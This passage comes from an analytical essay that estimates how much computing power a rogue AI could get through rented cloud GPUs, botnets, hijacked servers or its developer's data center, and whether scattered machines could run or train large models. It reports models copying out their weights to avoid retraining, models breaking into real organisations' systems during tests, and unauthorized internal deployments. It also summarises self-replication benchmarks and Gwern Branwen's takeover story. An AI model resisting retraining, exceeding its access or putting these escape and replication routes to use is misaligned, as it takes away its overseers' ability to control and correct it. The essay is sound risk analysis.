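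The second picture is more realistic because it requires training only one model, but it gives up some specialization. The skeptical commenter expected a model trained only on DNA sequences to predict them better than a model of the same size that also had to learn computer code. Specialists also need more memory. A thousand instances of Kimi K2.6 on one rack share a single set of weights, but every fully retrained specialist needs its own 500 gigabytes, so a rack could hold at most 26, with hardly any room for caches. A fleet of copies on limited hardware would therefore consist mostly of identical ones.

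Identical copies also share their mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may try fewer approaches than a thousand different people would, and all overlook the same thing. Adding more copies doesn't help. Giving them different instructions and information reduces the problem, but it can't remove a blind spot that comes from the weights.

Other commenters questioned whether a million additional minds would change much in a world of 8 billion people. devrandom replied that most people are busy keeping civilization running, while the copies could all work on AI research. One skeptic asked why far more people aren't already doing that work if it is so valuable. One reason is that few people have the talent and training them takes decades, whereas a new copy can start work as soon as there is hardware to run it. A million copies would be far more researchers than any AI company employs. But their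 experiments would also need chips, and running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments.

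## What share of this a rogue AI could obtain

A rogue AI would own none of these chips, so it would have to get computing power from somebody else. The fullest published analysis of how it might do so is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Such an agent would have to acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Its copies could then do the same.

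In 2024 no model could complete all of these steps. Some can now do so against easy targets, though hardware has become more expensive to rent. A rogue AI could get computing power from rented servers, from machines it hijacks, or from the data center where its developer already runs it.

### Computing power bought with money

An agent that rents its hardware can run only as many copies as its income pays for. If it spends everything it earns on rent, then

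instances next month = instances this month × monthly income per instance / monthly rent per instance.

On the previous section's figures, an instance of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 with a long context takes up a little over half an H100. At October's average rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100, that costs about $1,100 a month. The number of instances would double every month if each earned $2,200 a month, and would slowly shrink if each earned $1,000.

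A rogue AI would find it hard to earn more than the rent on its hardware, because anyone can download Kimi K2.6 and sell the same services. If investors bid up the price of hardware as Bostrom expects, an agent doing ordinary work could pay its rent but would have nothing left over. To grow, it would need income that its legal competitors don't have, either from crime or from doing the work better than other AI systems.

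A rogue AI could rent 42 H100s for $1 million a year, or about 42,000 for $1 billion. Since 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents are probably running at the end of 2026, $1 billion a year would pay for little more than 0.1 percent of them. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A rogue AI with $1 billion might also find nothing to rent, because on-demand GPUs were sold out in the spring.

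Cloud companies are in the best position to notice a rogue AI renting chips. They meter every chip, know which account pays for it and usually limit how much a new customer can rent. But a rogue AI running a large language model around the clock would look much like any AI company. If it pays with money obtained by fraud, banks and the victims may notice the fraud sooner.

An agent could also pay for access to a commercial model instead of running its own. The LessWrong post *personality self replicators* discusses agents that use a leading company's model in this way. Copying such an agent takes hardly any hardware, because only the software and text that direct the model need to be transferred. Depending on the provider is a serious weakness, since the provider can read the agent's requests and close its accounts. As open-weight models improve, these agents could switch to running models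 themselves.

### Botnets and hijacked servers

Criminals have been taking over other people's computers for decades, so their record gives some idea of what a rogue AI could get the same way. One of the largest recent botnets (networks of hijacked devices under one operator's control) is Kimwolf. The cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes.

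The whole Kimwolf botnet has only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, according to an estimate by Anthropic researchers reported in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Renting 40 H100s costs about $960,000 a year, or 48 cents per infected device. Kimwolf's operators make their money from attacks that flood websites with traffic, installing apps and selling the victims' bandwidth, according to SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks*. They don't sell the computing power, perhaps because it is worth so little.

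The type of device matters far more than the number. On the assumptions in the previous section, two million gaming computers would be about as fast as 100,000 H100s, or 2,500 times as fast as Kimwolf, although an average card could hold only a small model. Stanciuc also mentions a Chinese state-linked network of 1,500 routers and other devices, which could not run a large model. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a similar limit for prototype malware that used a language model already on the infected computer. Most computers have neither a language model nor a chip powerful enough to run one, so the technique works only on high-end workstations and some new PCs with special AI hardware.

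Cryptomining malware is the closest precedent, because it hijacks computers for their processors. In October 2026 researchers reported malware that had infected more than 3,400 servers to mine cryptocurrency (Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*). Together those servers would have the speed of about nine H100s if none had a GPU, or about 27,000 H100s if each had eight. The true figure is probably far closer to the low end, since few servers on the internet have such chips.

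Even servers without GPUs have some use. On the previous section's assumptions, 3,400 of them would have enough memory to hold about 1,700 copies of Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights, although each copy would run very slowly.

Somebody who takes over a company's cloud account can rent GPUs at the company's expense. At October's prices, a hundred servers with eight H100s each would cost about $53,000 a day. A small company would notice the charge within days, and its cloud provider would probably notice sooner. A very large customer might take longer.

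In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). Such a botnet could do enormous damage, but ordinary devices would add little computing power for their number. On the previous section's rough figures, the world's gaming cards, phones and ordinary servers together have the computing power of about 23 million H100s, spread over more than five billion machines, most of them too small for a large model. To run many copies of a leading model, the agents would have to get into AI data centers too.

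### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up a model on new hardware and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Success rates in the institute's evaluations rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. But RepliBench scores each task separately, and an agent that can do each one may still fail to do them all in a row.

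Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent one prompt and a target server with one security flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

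| Model | Where it ran | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI's servers | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | OpenAI's servers | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's servers | 2 of 36 (6%) |
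| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Anthropic's servers | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic's servers | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The A100 is the Nvidia chip generation before the H100 and rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the GPT and Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model instead. Their results show how well they can replicate a model, but not that they could escape from their developers.

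Copying the model was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs but ended up with a working copy in only six. Almost all of the improvement in Opus 4.6 came from the later steps. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all attempts. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

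A copy could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt. In separate experiments with the largest Qwen model, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second server and 6 percent at the third.

Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If an instance needed three one-hour attempts to make each copy, the population could double every three hours and grow a thousandfold in 30 hours. By comparison, Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. But such growth would need a thousand suitable servers. The researchers gave the agent its target, which had a suitable GPU and none of the defenses that companies normally use. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers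 that an agent can reach and break into.

Other tests give similar results. Import AI (2026) described an experiment in August in which an AI worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, completed the full attack about 37 percent of the time. The newsletter called this rate high enough to be concerning but low enough for the experiment to remain a useful test of future models. In laboratory research by the group CleverHans, infected machines without GPUs relied on the few with GPUs for reasoning. A network of mostly weak devices may therefore be more useful than its average hardware suggests if it includes some GPUs.

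Models have also broken into real companies' systems. In July 2026 news emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations during internal tests (Common Dreams). Anthropic said it had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). These incidents weaken the objection that models can break into only artificial targets built by researchers. But breaking into an organization's systems doesn't necessarily give a model GPUs it can use.

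Most of these tests measure whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but models have tried in situations designed to provoke them. According to Air and colleagues, one earlier study trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduced a more ordinary pressure, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. A model might copy itself there just to finish its job.

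### Small models on household devices

Anthropic has also studied whether AI could spread without data-center GPUs (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The company bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across them. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

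The researchers then planted an AI worm in a network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The worm had to find the other machines and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed the task, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

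Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, about six months after its release. That lag would be at the short end of the range found for gaming cards. Some results support their optimism. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

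Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. He said, "The experiment was engineered to succeed". The missing password matters most because it removed much of the difficulty. The instructions matter less, since a criminal could give the same ones. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers call the results an upper bound and say that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet.

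Saxton also tried a smaller model at home, on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each of the TV boxes. The one-billion-parameter model had permission to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't one of them and didn't exist. For now, a single household device can run only AI that makes mistakes of this kind.

The researchers expect such a worm to double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million. It would then have about as much computing power as Kimwolf, or roughly 40 H100s' worth. Internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate and quarantine the affected customers. The worm would be hard to eradicate, but it would add very little to the hardware available for running a powerful AI.

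### The developer's own data center

An AI that misuses its developer's hardware doesn't need to smuggle out its weights or pay to rent chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting one thousandth of that, or 1,700, would cost about $41 million a year. The developer's chips also have fast connections to one another, which hijacked computers in different places lack.

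The connections matter more as models grow. Nolan mentions estimates that some leading models have over 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes and fill the memory of 32 H100s, or four servers, before counting any instance's cache. A developer has thousands of suitable groups of servers, but they are rare outside the large data centers.

METR studied this possibility in a separate report in May 2026 and found that small unauthorized deployments were possible. Robert Wiblin, explaining the finding, traces the motive to training that rewards AI models for solving problems by any means they find. Only the developer could notice such a deployment. Researchers inside the company compete for chips, so a large unexplained job would delay somebody's experiment and probably attract attention. A small one might not, especially once AI agents start most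 experiments. But the developer can stop the model by turning off its own machines, so this source of computing power is the least secure for an AI that people have discovered.

### The story that made this overhang vivid

Gwern Branwen turned his list of overhangs into fiction in 2022 with *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*. In the story, an AI produced by a routine experiment escapes to a single server, steals money from a cryptocurrency and spends several hundred million dollars on cloud computing, at $50 million an hour. This gives it more than 100 times its original computing power. It then takes control of a billion devices, which gives it more than 10,000 times its original computing power, and sends small distilled versions of itself to the weaker ones. Within a week it has trained a far more capable successor, and people have lost control.

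By then the AI has used at least six "hardware overhangs", including distilling itself so that millions of instances can run, reaching the world's pool of hardware, and benefiting from cheaper computing through the experience curve. Branwen presented the story as a way to stretch the imagination, using only effects that machine-learning researchers already knew about.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* disagreed about the value of its technical detail. One knew many of the papers that Branwen links to but still couldn't work out how the AI was built. Another complained that some links don't support Branwen's claims, though a third disputed the example that reader gave. Another called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating tactic that buries opponents in more arguments than they can answer. Others replied that Branwen makes a single argument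 and supports each step, and several thought the concrete detail made the danger easier to imagine.

Some of the story's assumptions about hardware are also doubtful. At October's prices, $50 million an hour would rent 18 million H100s, or about half of the world's AI computing power. That much isn't available at short notice. In the story, the billion devices all have a Linux flaw and enough computing power to be useful, but most Linux devices in homes are small, and most gaming computers run Windows. The AI also makes versions of itself that are a hundredth of the size and only 1 percent less capable, but Epoch AI would be surprised if a model distilled to that size kept the original's broad abilities.

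The story also makes a more basic mistake in applying the experience curve, or Wright's law. It assumes that costs fall by 10 percent with each doubling of the computing the AI has used, so that 16 doublings cut them to a fifth. But Wright's law relates cost to the number of chips that factories have made, and running existing chips for longer doesn't increase that number.

These problems make a takeover within a week less plausible, but they don't affect the order of events. An agent would need only existing technology to steal a modest sum, rent servers and then look for machines to hijack.

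### Whether a small share would be enough

Skeptics have good reasons to expect a rogue AI's share to stay small. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they meter its use because they sell it or ration it among their own teams. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving a large model would look suspicious, since it would send hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network. The expert also thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of whether language models can reproduce and evolve, concludes that lineages of large models competing for computing power and energy are still far off.

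The table compares the examples in this section with the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026.

| Source | Example | H100-equivalents | Compared with 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | $1 million a year | 42 | 0.0001% |
| Rented chips | $100 million a year | 4,200 | 0.01% |
| Hijacked TV boxes | All of Kimwolf | 40 | 0.0001% |
| Hijacked gaming computers | 2 million machines | 100,000 | 0.25% |
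| Hijacked servers | 3,400 servers, from none with GPUs to all with eight H100s | 9 to 27,000 | Up to 0.07% |
| Developer's data center | A thousandth of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 | 1,700 | 0.004% |

Each example comes to well below 1 percent. The two largest are the least realistic, since nobody is known to have hijacked that many GPUs to run AI.

A very small share could still be dangerous. With 4,200 H100s, an agent could run about 7,500 instances of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts. A criminal gang has far fewer members, but a company with OpenAI's hardware could run 400 times as many instances, and would have better models. An agent with 0.01 percent of the world's computing power therefore couldn't expect to beat the leading developers in a race in AI research. But it might do serious harm where attack is easier than defense, and it could survive on much less computing power.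 *The Closing Window* considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and warns that shutting down such a model after it began to replicate could be extraordinarily difficult. The paper also notes that some AI systems may be able to spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

A shortage of chips raises rental prices, which a rogue AI would not pay if it stole computing time. But a shortage also makes theft easier to notice, because an owner who needs every chip is more likely to see that some have slowed down. The glut that began to appear in late November would make renting easier, and it would also make theft easier because unsold servers have no users to complain.

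## Whether scattered machines can run or train a large model

The previous section's total in H100-equivalents counts separate machines as if they were all in one building. That works for a model small enough to fit on each machine. A larger model has to be split among many machines, which must exchange data for every token over links hundreds of times slower than those in a data center. Their owners also keep switching them off.

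### A trillion parameters on sixteen gaming cards

Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, so they fit on sixteen gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, but leave almost no room for key-value caches.

Engineers can split a model in two ways. In tensor parallelism, every card computes part of every layer, and the cards combine their results after each layer, which is practical only over very fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds several consecutive layers and passes its result to the next card. That result is small, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model as wide as GPT-3, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). Pipelines are therefore the usual choice over the internet.

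But a token has to pass through all 16 cards before the model can start on the next one. If each step takes 50 milliseconds, including the card's computation, a token takes 0.8 seconds, so one instance writes about one token a second. A 20,000-token answer takes almost four and a half hours. In a chain of 50 average gaming cards, each token takes 2.5 seconds. The old server described earlier, with enough slow memory for the whole model, could write up to six tokens a second by itself.

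Serving many requests at once makes much better use of the cards. While one group of requests is at the fifth card, other groups can be at the rest. Leaving aside the time for computation,

time per token = number of cards × (delay + requests per group × data per request / bandwidth).

Four more cards bring the total memory to 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for caches. That is enough for 500 instances with 8,000 tokens of context each, in 20 groups of 25. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending the data for 25 requests takes about 80 milliseconds on top of the 50-millisecond delay. Each instance therefore generates only 0.4 tokens a second, and all 500 together generate about 190. With 128,000 tokens of context each, only 31 instances fit, and the total falls to about 30 tokens a second.

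A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on one card. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can generate up to 110 tokens a second with this model. Twenty cards running just one instance each could generate up to 2,200 tokens a second, more than ten times the combined output of the large model's 500 instances. The large model is more capable, but the small one runs at a useful speed and doesn't depend on 19 other people's machines.

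The chain stops if any one machine goes offline, which is a serious weakness. If each machine is online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are online together only 44 percent of the time, and all 50 only 8 percent. The chain therefore needs spare machines for every part of the model. When a machine goes offline, its part of the cache is also lost. In Borzunov and colleagues' system, Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine, so that a replacement can rebuild the lost cache. They tested this on a small model split over four cards, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that any transfer would fail. When generating 1,024 tokens, Petals produced 7.8 tokens a second, while a system that started again after each failure produced 0.5.

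### Measured speeds

Petals has run large models on machines owned by volunteers and university laboratories. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a newer system, BloomBee, on top of Petals and describe it in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. The table compares the two systems' speeds.

| Model | Machines | Connection | Tokens per second, each instance | Source |
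|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers in Europe and North America | Internet, 100 to 1,000 megabits a second | 0.83 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| BLOOM | 3 A100s | Simulated, 100 megabits, 100 ms round trip | 1.23 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| BLOOM | 3 A100s in one server | Direct fast links | 2.46 | Borzunov and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 T4s | Simulated, 100 megabits, 100 ms round trip | 1.57 | Borzunov and colleagues |
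| LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090s | Simulated, 20 megabits | 2.1 (67 in total for 32 requests) | Chen and colleagues |

When a model handles a single request, its speed depends on network delay and hardly at all on bandwidth. Cutting the bandwidth for Llama 2 from 1,000 megabits a second to 100 did not change its speed, but lengthening the round trip from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed it by almost a third. With 32 requests at once, bandwidth also affects speed. When the machines were spread across three American states, sending data took up 57 percent of the running time, compared with 18 percent in a data center.

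A draft model like the one described earlier reduces the number of trips. If it guesses K tokens and the large model accepts each with probability p, every trip yields about 1 + p × K tokens. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that a system combining drafts with other improvements, tested on ordinary Intel computers, was 2.8 times as fast as a simple pipeline on a local network and 4 times as fast with a delay of 100 milliseconds per hop. But every guess adds data to each transfer. When BloomBee served 32 requests at once, it used drafts only on a 45-gigabit link and switched them off at 500 megabits and below. Drafts could therefore speed up a few scattered instances to perhaps three or four tokens a second, but they are little help in running hundreds.

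Newer measurements are still in the same range. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) reports about 2.8 tokens a second for an ordinary pipeline running across distant machines. BlockTrain's own design avoids most of the delay by producing a whole passage in one trip through the machines, but it requires a different kind of model from those now in use.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

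In ordinary training on several machines, each machine calculates from its own share of the text how every weight should change. The machines then average these changes, called gradients, before any of them takes the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home connections for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters:

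time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days.

The factor of 2 is for sending and receiving. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years.

Training also needs far more memory than running a model, because it keeps gradients and other records for every weight. Borzunov and colleagues estimate that fully retraining BLOOM takes almost 3 terabytes, or about 17 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for a 4-bit copy. At that rate, a card with 32 gigabytes could train fewer than 2 billion parameters.

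Failures are common even in purpose-built clusters. Meta's largest Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). After a failure, Meta could swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy of the model. Home computers join and leave every few minutes, so a run that restarted each time would make hardly any progress.

None of this rules out training across several large data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart as feasible. Slow links and unreliable machines are much bigger obstacles than distance.

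### Exchanging updates rarely

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, has the machines train separately for long periods and compare results only occasionally. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe these steps:

1. Each of k workers, which can be whole clusters, starts from the same weights θ.
2. Worker i trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H ordinary steps and ends up with weights θ(i).
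3. The workers average their total changes: Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ(i)).
4. An outer optimizer updates the shared weights. In its simplest form, new θ = θ − α × Δ, where α sets the size of the update. The workers then start again from the new θ.

When α = 1, the simplest form averages the workers' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into each new one.

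Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. With eight workers that communicated once every 500 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30, although its machines communicated 500 times as often. Using that computing to train for eight times as many steps gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. The models had at most 400 million parameters, so the results don't show that DiLoCo works equally well for today's larger models.

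More workers make DiLoCo less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one worker to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If efficiency keeps falling at that rate, 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same performance.

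Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the transfer time from 5,000 years to ten. Developers can also shrink each update by sending only the largest changes and storing each one in a few bits. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that exchanged updates every 30 steps and made them 146 times smaller. Together, those two savings would cut the transfer time for DeepSeek-V3 to a little over a year.

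DiLoCo requires every worker to hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, instead split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines with the same stage averaged 5 percent of their weights at a time in the background, so that no machine had to wait. This design also means that someone who seizes one machine doesn't get the whole model. Compression can also help with long texts. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), training a small model (800 million parameters) on texts of 132,000 tokens was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than in a cluster, but compression removed almost all of the difference.

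### The largest runs over the internet

The largest such run, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the training formula.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Hardware at one time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight B200s | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
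| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 100 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of peak speed |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Anyone could join, so the organizers guarded against cheating with software that checked whether each update improved the model's predictions and limited how much any one update could change the model. Participants were paid through a blockchain, so an AI with money might attract hardware the same way, without breaking into any computers.

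Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run needed eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are Blackwell data-center chips. The run is therefore good evidence that small clusters can train a model together over ordinary internet connections, but not that household computers can.

Pluralis-8B comes closer to that. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a central cluster. But Pluralis itself ran 44 of the roughly 100 machines, including all those that held the model's first and last stages. Contributors needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, which rules out most home computers. All the machines together did only as much computing per second as about 22 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

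Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the training of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave for those internet runs. If frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now several thousandfold. Internet training had been growing faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020, and at those rates it would catch up in five and a half years.

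Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains, a conclusion the company has an interest in. Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology but doubts that such projects can gather enough hardware this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days would yield 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, around $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

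### The dispute under Branwen's story

A reader of Branwen's story who had written software for supercomputers thought it absurd that an AI spread across cloud computers could come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance. The reader based that number partly on delay, since a message crosses a data-center switch in under 100 nanoseconds but takes tens of milliseconds to travel between clouds.

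Branwen replied that much of the AI's training in the story consists of independent practice attempts, a kind of work that volunteers' computers had already done for the Go program Leela Zero. He put the measured loss of efficiency from training a small language model over the internet at about a factor of five. An AI that steals its computing power can tolerate such waste. It also has to train the large model only once, by any method and in any place that works, so it could take over a supercomputer if scattered machines are too slow.

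Training runs since then support Branwen's view on efficiency. A delay 100,000 times longer makes training 100,000 times slower only if the machines wait for one another at every step, and Covenant-72B's machines waited for 70 seconds every 20 minutes. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions an earlier volunteer run that finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, whereas a server with eight V100s would have needed over three months.

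The "only once" argument is weaker, because a single frontier run takes so much computing. A run 1,000 times the size of Covenant-72B would take 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The 4,200 H100s that $100 million a year can rent would need about nine years at 40 percent of peak speed. Two million hijacked gaming computers would need about 140 days if they worked as well as a cluster, seven months at Pluralis-8B's efficiency, and over three years if the sixfold loss from using thousands of workers also applied. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could do it in eight days. Branwen's supercomputer is therefore the more plausible route, but the AI would have to control a very large one for weeks or months without anyone stopping it.

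The 4,200 H100s could repeat Covenant-72B's training run in about three days. An AI can also improve without pretraining a new model. A single server is enough to distill a reasoning model into an existing open-weight one, and Petals lets a user train a small set of additional weights while the shared ones stay fixed. A rogue AI could adapt or specialize existing models in these ways, but it couldn't expect to overtake the leading developers.

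### Scattered practice, central learning

One commenter on devrandom's post imagined many copies of an AI sending reports to a few thousand central GPUs, where all the training would happen. Reinforcement learning already works somewhat like this. Many machines run the model to produce practice attempts, and a smaller group uses the best and worst attempts to update the weights. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, so the machines don't have to wait for each other.

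The company Prime Intellect used this method over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines produced the attempts, using about four times as much computing as the machines that did the training. Its later project, SYNTHETIC-2, let anyone contribute hardware, from consumer cards to large clusters, to generate training data.

Home connections can handle the traffic. A 20,000-token attempt is about 80 kilobytes of text, which uploads in a hundredth of a second at 60 megabits a second. The new weights for a model of this size total 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each and take over half an hour to transfer at the same speed, though machines can keep working with the old weights in the meantime.

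This division of labor works best when each machine can hold the whole model. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) explains that splitting a model across machines leaves cards idle while data travels between them, and that the caches fill the memory before there are enough simultaneous requests to keep the processors busy. Gaming cards could therefore produce practice attempts for a small model but not for a frontier one. A small model's attempts are of limited use for training a much larger model, which has to be trained on its own mistakes. Copies of the small model could still collect information, test answers that a program can check, and report problems they failed to solve.

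### Which hardware counts for what

| Hardware | Running copies | Training successors |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centers | Any current model, quickly and in large numbers | Frontier models from scratch |
| Separate servers with eight data-center GPUs | Models the size of Kimi K2.6 | Adapting existing models; training at Covenant-72B's scale if about 20 work together |
| Gaming cards | Models up to about 40 billion parameters on the best cards, 10 billion on an average one | Practice attempts for small models; slow training of small models on the better cards |
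| Ordinary servers without GPUs | Large mixture-of-experts models, at a few tokens a second | Collecting and checking data |
| Phones and TV boxes | Very small models | Almost nothing |

At present, only the first row matters much for training a frontier model, and within it only clusters with fast links between them. Which hardware matters for running copies depends on the size of the model. The world's roughly 200 million gaming cards could hold at least 200 million copies of a model with 10 billion parameters. The same cards, connected in chains of 50, could hold only 4 million copies of Kimi K2.6's weights. Each chain would have almost no memory left for caches, take seconds to generate a token and stop whenever one of its owners turned off a computer.

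## The kinds combined in one estimate, and what countermeasures change

The number of instances equals the hardware within reach divided by the hardware per instance, and each kind of overhang changes one part of this formula. The table adds a fifth row for the machines that trained the model, which are not on Branwen's list.

| Overhang | Term it changes | Who benefits | How fast it grows | What would reveal it | What shrinks it |
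|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Hardware within reach, first of all for training | The richest developers | Shrinks as spending on the largest training runs rises | A training run many times larger than any before | Developers spending the money |
| Experience curve | Hardware within reach at a fixed budget | Anyone who buys chips, and renters if rents follow | 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year | Prices per unit of computing speed | Shortages, slower production |
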